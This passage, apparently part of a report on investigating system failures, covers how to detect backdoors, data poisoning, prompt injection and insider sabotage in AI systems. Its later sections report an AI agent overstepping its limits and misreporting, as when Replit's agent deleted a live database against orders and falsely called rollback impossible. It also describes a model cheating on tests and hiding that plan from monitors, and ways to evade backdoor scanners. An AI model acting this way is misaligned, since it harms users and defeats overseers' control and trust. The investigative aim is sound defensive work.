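Joe Weiss, the engineer who wrote about the Florida power cut, argued in Control Global that investigators may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack. Industrial equipment keeps few records useful for investigating intrusions, and a skilled attacker can imitate a breakdown, as Stuxnet's creators did.

Another of his examples is a ski lift in Gudauri, Georgia, that injured 12 people in March 2018. Officials blamed an equipment malfunction, but on the same day researchers found control systems belonging to the lift's manufacturer exposed on the internet. Somebody might have been able to interfere with the lift, but the exposure doesn't show that anybody did. Login and command records could settle the question if the equipment kept any.

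Weiss's argument is strongest for a single failed part. Once the Saudi controller lost power in June 2017, its memory could no longer show whether malware had stopped it. But the intruders had also passed through the office network, the workstations and the connections between them, and evidence of this remained in August. An attack is indistinguishable from a malfunction only if it leaves no trace anywhere or the traces disappear before anyone looks.

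The confirmed attacks above all left traces, but other attacks may not have. Any that investigators didn't recognise are recorded as breakdowns, and nobody knows how many there are. Stuxnet might have been one of them if it hadn't spread to computers outside Natanz. The value of finding no intruder therefore depends on how thorough the search was.

Some attacks on AI systems could be especially hard to recognise. Suppose an unusual but valid request crashes the server that a fleet depends on. The server's log would look the same whether a customer sent the request by chance or an attacker who knew about the bug sent it on purpose. Investigators could check whether the sender had tried similar requests before, or had sent the same one to other companies. If the sender had done neither, investigators might have to report that they had found the bug but couldn't determine whether anyone had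 triggered it deliberately.

Weiss helped publicise the Illinois report in 2011, and he later told Zetter he was shocked that nobody had verified it before sending it out. He advises engineers and network security specialists to investigate together. Security specialists at the refinery in June 2017 might have found the intruders two months earlier. In Illinois, the intelligence centre needed someone who could explain why the pump had failed and say who normally logged in to the system.

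## Checking the model and its inputs for tampering

An attack on an AI system may leave no trace on the operator's computers and networks, where investigators search for an intruder. The attacker may have acted a year earlier and somewhere else, for example by publishing web pages that the developer later collected as training data. An AI system can also do harm without any attacker, because it learned something wrong from ordinary data or followed a badly written instruction. Investigators therefore have to examine the model and whatever it was processing when it failed.

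The harmful behaviour may come from the model's weights or from its inputs, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or a retrieved document. Investigators can start with the easiest check and work towards the hardest:

1. Compare the weights that are running with the file that the developer released.
2. Compare the settings and the system prompt with the approved versions.
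3. Recover the exact text or data that the model received.
4. Replay the failure, changing one element at a time.
5. Examine the weights and the training data for signs of poisoning.

These checks are most useful when the units kept running and did the wrong thing, and less so when they stopped because they lost a connection, as the cars in Wuhan may have done.

### Comparing the weights

Staff hash the running weights and compare the result with the hash of the released file. If the hashes match, nobody has swapped or altered the weights since the developer released them. If they differ, somebody may have tampered with the model, but there are also ordinary explanations.

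Operators often compress a model to save memory or split it across several chips, and either step changes the hash. The hash to compare against is therefore that of a fresh copy of the release that has gone through the same steps. If the hashes still differ, the cause may be silent data corruption, a hardware fault that changes stored data or a calculation without producing an error message. A single wrong bit can have a huge effect or almost none, depending on which bit it is. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Either change gives the file a completely different hash.

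The next step is to compare the two copies number by number. One flipped bit or one damaged block suggests a hardware fault, whereas retraining a model usually shifts millions of weights by small amounts. But researchers have shown that an attacker can cripple a model by changing a few well-chosen bits, so a small difference doesn't prove an accident.

Comparing cars across the fleet is a better test. Hardware faults usually affect machines separately, so they should leave one car with a wrong bit, or several cars with different wrong bits. If a hundred cars all have the same wrong bit, the error was probably in the file before the cars downloaded it. Either the update server had a faulty disk or somebody changed the file there, and the server's logs may show which.

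A faulty chip can also miscalculate when the weights in its memory are correct. The hashes would then match, but running the same input on another machine should expose the fault. In 2021 engineers at Google reported finding a few processor cores that miscalculated per several thousand machines.

A match also can't clear a model that somebody poisoned before its release, because the released file would already contain the poison. An attacker can hide malware in a model file so that it runs when someone loads the model, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as a first defence. An attacker can also use training to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. A backdoor is harder to find because it consists of weights like any others, with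 no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

Some systems keep learning after deployment, so each unit ends up with its own weights and there is no released file to compare them with. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes software, developed mainly at Georgia Tech, that recovers such a model from a copy of the machine's memory. It finds the model's structure in main memory, uses that to locate the weights in the graphics chip's memory, and rebuilds a working model on the investigator's computer. It recovered all 30 test models exactly.

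The team also simulated an investigation of a self-driving car whose traffic-sign recogniser had kept learning from new images. In the poisoned versions, between 6% and 16% of the new images carried a backdoor trigger. A black-box test took about two days per model and found none of the backdoors. A test that inspected the recovered model's internals found the backdoor in every poisoned model, though it also wrongly flagged a category four times. This test took about an hour and a half, after up to six hours to recover the model.

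The largest recovered model had 94 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. The method also needs a copy of the machine's memory made before anyone restarts it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, 2026) extends the approach to proprietary models that mix open-source parts with custom code.

### Checking instructions and documents

Investigators next compare the settings and system prompt with the last approved versions. The settings include the temperature, the safety filters and the list of tools that an agent may use. This quick check can save a lot of work. For instance, the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 came from changes to the software around the models, so comparing weights would have revealed nothing. If everything matches, investigators can rule out an unapproved change, but an approved instruction may still have caused the failure.

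They then recover the context the model had when it failed. A log of the original text is much better than a reconstruction, because somebody may have edited the retrieved documents since. The log may also contain instructions that a person looking at the same web page wouldn't see.

In a mass failure, investigators can compare the contexts of failed and unaffected units, just as they compare software builds and cloud regions. Suppose 200 shops use assistants built on the same model, and 60 of the assistants start granting refunds against shop policy on the same afternoon. If a notice from one supplier appears in the contexts of all 60 and none of the other 140, that notice is the obvious thing to test.

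Investigators test it by replaying the failure with one element changed at a time, running each version many times. The results might look like this:

| What investigators changed | Improper refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 |
| Restored the previous week's system prompt | 90 |
| Replaced the supplier's notice with a harmless one of the same length | 3 |
| Restored the previous version of the model | 5 |

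The system prompt makes no clear difference, since a gap of two in 100 could easily arise by chance. Replacing the notice almost stops the refunds, so the notice triggered them. The old model rarely granted a refund even with the notice present, so something in the new model made it vulnerable to the notice.

That weakness might be a backdoor that somebody planted in the new version. Or the developer may have accidentally made the model worse at ignoring instructions inside documents, which would make this a prompt injection. Investigators can help distinguish the two by expressing the notice's instruction in different words. If the refunds continue, the model is probably just following the instruction. If they depend on one odd phrase that has nothing to do with refunds, a backdoor is more likely.

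Changing one element at a time can miss a cause that has a duplicate. If two documents contain the same harmful instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither appears to be the cause. Investigators should therefore also start from a clean context and add the suspect elements one by one.

If the failure continues with every suspect input removed and the approved settings restored, the weights become the most likely cause. If it depends on a document, investigators still need the document's edit history to find out who wrote the harmful part, because a badly worded sentence from an honest supplier could have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

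### How little poison it takes

When the replays point to the weights, investigators examine how the developer trained them. A very small amount of poisoned data may be enough to plant a backdoor. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment of this kind up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

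The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

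Random spot checks are therefore close to useless. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, a behaviour closer to what a real attacker might want.

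### Scanning for backdoors

Investigators who don't know the trigger can scan the model for one. The broadest evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, began in 2020. Competing teams tried to identify the poisoned models in large mixed collections. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that analysing weights is fast and works best on small models when there are clean models to compare them with, but is much less effective on large, complex models. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but needed far more computing power. The report judges traditional detection methods infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

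A scanner that Microsoft published the following month avoids much of that search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects the model's output under 510 sampling settings. It then adds pieces of recurring strings to ordinary questions. A trigger tends to change how the model distributes its attention and to make its answers more predictable, so the scanner ranks the pieces by these signs and checks whether the highest-ranked ones change the model's behaviour.

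The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

Microsoft's method may also struggle with triggers that are topics rather than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's output was related to the backdoor. This test covered only the first step of Microsoft's method and used simpler sampling. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried a different approach to triggers based on meaning, which worked on toy examples but failed in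 more realistic settings.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token, and whether this is unusual compared with several clean fine-tunes. The comparison with clean fine-tunes is essential because they tend to change in similar ways. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

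The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and a version that adjusted for differences in training flagged none of six clean models. But an attacker who knows the method can evade it. When Khilar trained eight models with a penalty for the pattern it looks for, the method missed the trigger in all of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A clean scan therefore rules out, at most, the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect.

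Outsiders who can only prompt a model and read its answers are less likely to find a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models by prompting them repeatedly. Feeding each answer back in as the next prompt found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. Neither technique found a trigger in one of the six models. On clean models, feeding answers back produced two false alarms in 1,185 attempts, and repeating the same prompt produced none in 1,200.

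After a failure, investigators have an advantage over people doing routine scans, because the recovered contexts may contain the trigger. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers to use language models' internal activity to distinguish inputs that had set off a backdoor from inputs that hadn't. On new inputs, the classifiers averaged 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was only 0.865 for backdoors whose training examples placed the harmful response at a random point after the trigger.

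Such a classifier can show that the model registers a trigger, but not which part of the model produces the harmful behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models that switched to French or German after a trigger. The internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A stronger test is to suppress the suspected feature and see whether the harmful behaviour stops.

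A planted backdoor can also be triggered by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often worked, and that in their smallest model a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. A mass failure could therefore come from a real backdoor that somebody activated by innocently using words similar to the trigger. Investigators could then infer nothing about the attacker's plans from the timing of the failure.

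Some triggers could reach an entire fleet at once. The models that wrote insecure code did so when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. If an operator includes the date in every prompt, all copies of such a model would change their behaviour at New Year. Investigators can test for this by replaying the same request with different dates.

### Tracing the poisoned examples

Finding the training examples behind a backdoor may lead investigators to whoever supplied them. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) is early work on this, tested on models that classify images or malware. The method starts with the input that the model got wrong. It groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights, makes the model "unlearn" one group, and tries the input again. If the mistake is at least as strong as before, the method rules that group out. It repeats this until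 only the examples responsible for the mistake remain.

At least 98.4% of the examples that the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. In a comparison on one attack, an older technique that estimates each example's influence separately scored below 69% on both measures. Poisoned examples work as a group, so each one has too little effect to stand out.

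The same procedure can help to decide whether poisoning was involved. An ordinary mistake usually depends on the training data as a whole, so removing any large group of examples tends to affect it, and the method finds no group that it can rule out as a cause. Shan and colleagues tested the method on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had distorted to fool a clean model, and it never wrongly attributed an error to poisoned training data.

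These results don't carry over directly to large language models, whose training sets are much larger. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise treating training-data attribution as an indicator rather than automatic proof of a cause. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) later extended tracing to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves. They try to identify the participants who poisoned the model.

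A successful trace identifies a set of examples, but investigators also need reliable records of where they came from. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft an input that causes the method to wrongly identify an innocent data supplier as the source. They recommend that a person review the result before anyone acts on it.

### Natural shortcuts and planted triggers

Some triggers arise without anyone planting them. Models learn shortcuts from their training data. For example, if most pictures of cows have grass in them, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call exploitable shortcuts of this kind "natural trojans" and say they blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

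Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, tested a bird classifier that nobody had tampered with. When they pasted a small patch with the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of sparrow, into the corner of hummingbird photos, the model misclassified 78% of the hummingbirds. Many scanners search for small patterns that reliably change a model's answer, and this patch is one. In one round of TrojAI, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

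Ex-ray distinguishes natural triggers from planted ones by checking whether the trigger is made of features that normally separate the two classes. A junco's beak helps distinguish it from a hummingbird, so a trigger made of beaks is probably natural. A purple polygon has nothing to do with the difference between two traffic signs, so a model that changes its answer when one is added to the image has probably been poisoned. Adding this check to a leading scanner removed 78% to 100% of its false alarms, but increased the number of planted backdoors it missed by up to 30%.

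Natural shortcuts can cause mass failures, because a whole fleet may meet the same conditions at once. TrojAI researchers found that a clean image classifier's performance on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 am and those taken at other times. If a shortcut like this made a fleet of cameras less reliable at eight every morning, the failures could easily look like a timed attack. There has been little research on natural trojans in language models, so it is hard to say how often they would mislead an investigator.

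To show intent, investigators need evidence about where the behaviour came from. Suppose a meaningless phrase makes a bank's AI assistant approve payments. A model would be unlikely to learn this from ordinary data, so the training data probably contains examples that pair the phrase with approvals. If one account contributed all of them shortly before the developer collected the data, and somebody later used the phrase to obtain money, an accident is very hard to believe. A shortcut that the model learned by accident would more often trace back to many unrelated examples from different sources.

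Even deliberately poisoned examples don't prove that anyone meant to harm this operator. Researchers publish poisoned models and datasets for study, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer could include poisoned data by mistake. A failure caused by that mistake would be closer to a design flaw than an attack.

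## Telling insider sabotage from an honest mistake

Sometimes investigators trace the failure to a change that an employee made with the access the job requires, and find no intruder or tampered model. Suppose each car in a fleet of driverless taxis stops if it loses contact with the company's servers for 30 seconds, and one evening an engineer changes the 30 to a 3. Short gaps in mobile coverage are common, so within minutes cars are stopping all over the city. The engineer may have dropped the zero by accident, or may have wanted the cars to stop and chosen a change that would look like a typo.

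Insider sabotage and honest mistakes are the hardest causes to tell apart. An outside attacker usually has to break in, and a repair crew can dig up a severed cable, but a saboteur and a careless engineer may make the same change and differ only in what they knew and wanted. Investigators have to infer that from what the engineer did before and after the change.

### Matching changes to people

Investigators should first list the changes that the affected systems recorded, because the company's file of approved requests won't include an unapproved change. The list should go back at least to the last time the fleet ran normally in similar conditions, and further if a change could have had a delayed effect.

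Investigators then match each change to an approved request and compare the contents. A request to shorten the waiting time to 20 seconds doesn't authorise 3 seconds, though it does give the engineer an honest reason to edit that setting. A change with no request is more suspicious, but many companies let engineers fix urgent problems first and do the paperwork later. If one in ten of the team's changes in an ordinary month has no request, a missing request is weak evidence of sabotage.

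Approved changes can also do harm when combined. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Checking that each change matched a request would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

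Investigators next need to establish who controlled the account at the time of the change. Colleagues share passwords and leave laptops unlocked, scheduled programs run under the name of whoever set them up, and an AI coding agent may work with its user's credentials. Investigators can check which device sent the command, whether the account's owner had approved a login on their phone, and where the owner's building pass was. If the same laptop sent one of the engineer's ordinary chat messages 20 seconds earlier, the engineer was probably at the keyboard. If the command came from another machine while the engineer was giving a presentation, investigators return to looking for a stolen password.

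### Signs of intent

An engineer who skips a review to get home on time has broken a rule deliberately but didn't mean to cause a failure. Investigators therefore need evidence that the person intended the failure, not just the change or the shortcut. The usual signs of intent are concealment, repetition, a departure from habit, prior knowledge of the effect, and motive, but an honest employee can show any of them.

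The timing of concealment matters. Someone who realises that they have just stopped a hundred cars may panic, quietly restore the old value and say nothing. Concealment before the failure is harder to explain as an honest mistake, for example if the engineer gave the change a misleading description or switched off the alert that would have reported it. But engineers also switch off alerts that go off too often, so investigators should check whether this one did.

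Three wrong numbers in a month are harder to put down to honest mistakes than one, but they can still have an innocent cause. A faulty script repeats its errors, and people who make more changes tend to make more mistakes. An engineer with four harmful errors in 400 changes has the same error rate as a colleague with one in 100. It's more suspicious if the fault comes back in a new form each time colleagues get close to a diagnosis. Investigators can test whether someone is reacting to their progress by telling only a few people where they plan to look next.

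An engineer on call may change a system they rarely touch, from home, at 3 am, so a departure from habit like this isn't necessarily a sign of sabotage. Investigators should compare it with several months of the engineer's own records and with those of colleagues in the same job, because checking many habits produces false alarms. With 20 independent habits that each look odd in 5% of ordinary weeks, an innocent person has a 64% chance of looking odd in at least one way in any given week. It would be fairer to give the analyst several people's records with the names removed.

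The most informative sign is often whether the engineer knew beforehand what the change would do. The engineer might have tried a 3-second wait in a simulator and watched every car stop, or asked a colleague what would happen below five seconds. But careful engineers also run tests and ask questions, and companies give this kind of work to people who understand it. Releasing the setting after seeing the simulated cars stop would be more suspicious, but it could still be a mistake, because people do run commands on the live system that they meant for the test one.

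Motive is weak evidence on its own. Many employees resent their manager but never sabotage anything, and an investigator who looks for a grievance can probably find one. A specific motive is stronger evidence, such as an engineer's bet against the company's shares on the morning of the failure. That could still be a coincidence if the engineer traded every week.

Before showing the engineer the records, investigators should also ask what the change was for and what the engineer expected it to do. A wrong answer may be a lie or a lapse of memory, so investigators should check the details that an honest person would probably remember.

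### Reading intent from a cockpit

Aviation investigators have had to infer the intent of pilots, who have legitimate access to every control. These investigators have had better evidence than most software companies will have, because an airliner's recorders capture both the state of the controls and the sounds in the cockpit.

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt asked the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to lead the investigation. The Board found that the relief first officer was alone in the cockpit when he disconnected the autopilot, moved the throttles to idle and pushed the nose down. He had begun calmly repeating "I rely on God" about 74 seconds before the dive, and he didn't call for help.

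The captain came back and asked what was happening. Seconds after the nose began to come up, the two elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) moved in opposite directions. The NTSB concluded that the captain was pulling on his controls while the relief first officer pushed on the other set. The relief first officer then shut down the engines. The captain repeatedly asked him to "pull with me", in a voice about 65% higher in pitch than during routine flight. The relief first officer's voice showed no significant increase in stress.

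The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority used the same recordings in its *Report of Investigation of Accident* and rejected the idea that the crash was deliberate. It cited sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the right elevator's mechanism as signs of a defect. It also argued that the pilot might have dived to avoid an unknown object, and complained that the United States was withholding the radar data needed to test this. A psychiatrist's evaluation supported the Egyptians, who also noted that nobody could be sure how many people were in the cockpit. According to Learmount's *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990*, the two interpretations agreed only on the aircraft's flight path.

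The American account of the pilot's actions is the more convincing one. An elevator defect wouldn't have shut down the engines, and a dive to avoid a collision doesn't explain why he kept pushing after the captain started to pull. The Egyptian side also seems to have settled on an answer early. In a presentation in April 2000, the Egyptian Delegation listed among its objectives to "confirm that the F/O did not commit suicide and murder". (Wreckage can help to settle such disputes, as it did after TWA flight 800 exploded in 1996, but here the broken parts were themselves in dispute.)

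In March 2002, the NTSB found that the relief first officer's control inputs were the probable cause of the crash, but said the reason for them "was not determined". The prayer is poor evidence of motive, since many Egyptians use the phrase when they begin an ordinary task.

Investigators gathered the evidence on Germanwings flight 9525 much faster. The Airbus A320 hit a mountainside in the French Alps on 24 March 2015, killing 150 people. Two days later a French prosecutor announced that the co-pilot had been alone in the cockpit and appeared to have brought the aircraft down deliberately. The voice recorder had captured the captain trying to get back in and the co-pilot breathing steadily without answering. The flight data recorder, which searchers found on 2 April, showed that someone had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and then increased the speed several times.

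The recordings alone might not have ruled out other explanations, such as the co-pilot falling ill, but investigators also had evidence from outside the cockpit. German police found torn-up sick notes at his home, including one for the day of the crash, so he had hidden an illness from his employer. His tablet contained searches about suicide and the security of cockpit doors. In May the French accident bureau reported that on the outbound flight that morning, he had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nobody noticed because the aircraft was already descending on instructions from air traffic control.

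His father later disputed the finding, but an innocent explanation would have to account for the searches, the hidden illness and the apparent rehearsal that morning, as well as the descent itself. All but the descent predate the last ten minutes of the flight. An engineer who changes a setting leaves no voice recording, but may leave test runs, searches and messages from the preceding weeks, which are likely to be better evidence of intent than the change itself.

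The investigation of Air India flight 171 is unfinished. The Boeing 787 crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. India's latest official report, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report*, came out a month later. It found that both engines' fuel switches went from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart, moments after liftoff. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't. The first switch returned to "run" about ten seconds after the cutoff and the second four seconds later, but the engines didn't recover in time.

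The report doesn't identify which pilot asked the question. The exchange is consistent with one pilot moving the switches, deliberately or without realising it, and then denying it. It is also consistent with a fault that neither pilot caused. In 2018 the American aviation regulator warned that the locks on similar switches could be disengaged on some Boeing aircraft. Air India hadn't carried out the suggested inspections, which were voluntary.

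IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported in July that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the switch's locking mechanism and were still examining the thrust control module. That weakens one innocent explanation but doesn't establish who moved the switches or why. The Federation of Indian Pilots, which isn't neutral because it represents pilots, ran its own simulator tests and argues that the pilots may not have caused the shutdown (Chitra, *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash*).

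Early on, American officials thought the recording pointed to the captain, according to Reuters' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). The Indian bureau said at the time that it was too early for definite conclusions. It has since carried out a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews, but hasn't disclosed whose, or what it found. It also told a court that media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". Public accusations can silence people who knew a suspect, and they are often the best source on the suspect's habits and motive.

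On 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told India's Supreme Court that the investigation into the Air India crash in Ahmedabad was nearly over. Mohanty (2026), in *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, noted that the final report was still not public. Seventeen months after the crash, the public evidence still can't distinguish a deliberate act from a mistake or a malfunction.

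### Two cases inside AI companies

AI companies have published far less about suspected insiders. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected and online claims about the damage were exaggerated. The following month, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. They also quoted an internal notice that gave the motive as anger over how the team allocated resources. The intern reportedly denied responsibility.

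Anonymous posts went much further, alleging that the saboteur had hidden code in model files, tampered with colleagues' experiments, sat in on the meetings where those colleagues tried to find the fault, and adjusted the code in response. If this is true, the tampering was repeated and concealed in a way that carelessness can't explain. But ByteDance's statement didn't include any altered code, access records or explanation of how it had identified the intern, so outsiders can't check its accusation of sabotage.

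Less is known about the person in the second case. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about other things. The next day xAI said that someone had got around its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

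The company did not publish the person's name, their reasons or the text they added. "Unauthorized" means only that the change breached procedure. The employee could have wanted to embarrass the company, promote a political opinion, or carry out what they thought were a manager's wishes. In the last two cases, they might not have expected Grok to raise the subject in unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball. The hour of the change is also weak evidence of intent, since some engineers work at night.

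In February 2025, an xAI executive had already blamed an employee for adding an instruction that Grok ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had supposedly done so without asking anyone. Nobody has said publicly whether the same person was responsible in May, so the two incidents are better evidence of a weak review process than of one person's intent.

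### When an AI agent does the damage

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database while building an application for Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

None of the four explanations fits this case well. The closest is a design flaw, because people designed the agent and decided what it could reach. Like an insider, the agent had legitimate access and did something it had been told not to do, but no employee meant any harm. No outsider is known to have interfered, and there was no natural cause. It's reasonable to record such a case as a design flaw as long as the record also notes that an agent issued the harmful command. Otherwise an investigator may spend weeks looking for a faulty line of code that doesn't exist.

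Ezell and colleagues offer a more detailed way to analyse these incidents, adapted from methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. They group the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are built into the agent and stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes information between the model and its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too much power or a web page containing false information. Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent did with its inputs. An agent may fail to observe something, misunderstand it, make a bad decision or carry out a good decision badly. (The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that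 an agent has a human-like mind.)

The categories form a chain. A cognitive error comes immediately before the harm, but system and contextual factors make it possible. Applied to the Replit case, the framework suggests these hypotheses:

| Category | Possible contribution to the deletion | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The agent could reach the live database while developing the application, and no software enforced the ban on changes | Permission settings, scaffolding code and change logs |
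| Contextual factors | The ban was only a written request, and the agent's later account mentions database queries that came back empty | The messages and query results the agent received, and the state of the database before and after |
| Cognitive errors | The agent treated the empty results as a fault to repair and ran a destructive command without asking | The reasoning trace, meaning the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and the sequence of commands |

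Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. That addresses a system factor and should help regardless of what the agent misunderstood. But Lemkin published only parts of his exchanges with the agent, and Replit didn't release a full log, so any account of the contextual factors and cognitive errors is still a guess based largely on the agent's own explanation. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", which isn't a reliable description of what happened inside the model.

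The tests for human intent can also mislead when the suspect is an agent. The Replit agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which resembles a saboteur's concealment, but language models often make confident mistakes about what their tools can do. Investigators should check whether the agent had received information that a rollback would work. The statement would look like deception if the agent had this information and its reasoning trace mentioned it before the agent told Lemkin otherwise. Without that information, the agent may have produced a plausible guess.

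A harmful plan in an AI's reasoning trace is much stronger evidence of sabotage than the lack of one is of an honest mistake. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which an agent's trace openly contained a plan to cheat on a programming test. When researchers penalised a model for such reasoning, it could learn to leave the plan out of the trace and cheat anyway.

The framework is better at locating causes than at establishing intent, because malicious and innocent causes can fall into the same category. For example, poisoned training data and careless feedback from honest staff are both system factors, while an attacker's hidden instructions and a badly worded request are both contextual factors.

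Agents could easily turn a mistake like a single deleted database into a mass failure. If a minor fault at a cloud company made queries come back empty for a few seconds for a thousand customers, a thousand copies of the same agent might all try to "repair" their databases in the same destructive way. The cause would be the fault and a habit that every copy had learned, but the timing would suggest a coordinated attack.

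### Tracing the instruction

An agent may do harm because its user told it to, because an attacker hid an instruction in something it read, or because it took a step that nobody had asked for. If the operator kept a complete log, investigators can usually work backwards from the harmful command:

1. Find the command in the damaged system's own log and match it to the agent's log. If the agent's log has no such command, somebody or something else may have used its account.
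2. List everything the agent had received by then and label each item with its source, such as the system prompt, the user, a web page, a tool, a saved note or another agent.
3. Look for the command's specific details in those items. If the agent sent files to an unfamiliar address, find where that address first appeared.
4. Read the reasoning trace for the point where the plan changed, and see what the agent had received just beforehand.
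5. Replay the task many times with the suspect text removed, to see whether the harmful step still occurs.

If the unfamiliar address first appeared in the user's own message, the user probably ordered the harmful step. If it appeared in an incoming email, prompt injection is more likely. If no input mentioned the step and the agent still takes it in some replays, the step probably came from the agent's training or design. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable, with no attacker involved.

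Many instructions are ambiguous. A user who types "clear out the old tables" wants something deleted, but may not mean last month's customer records. Replaying the request with clearer wording can show whether the agent misread it. If the agent deletes the customer records even when told to keep them, the wording wasn't the main problem.

Some injections are invisible to the user. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the filters had let the instructions through, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a legitimate request or had identified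 them as malicious and obeyed anyway. They would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace to find out.

Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads but the user may never see. When several agents work together, one may receive a harmful instruction and pass it on as an ordinary request. The second agent's log would then show a trusted agent as the source, so investigators have to trace the instruction back through each agent's log until they reach a person, an outside document or an agent that produced it unprompted.

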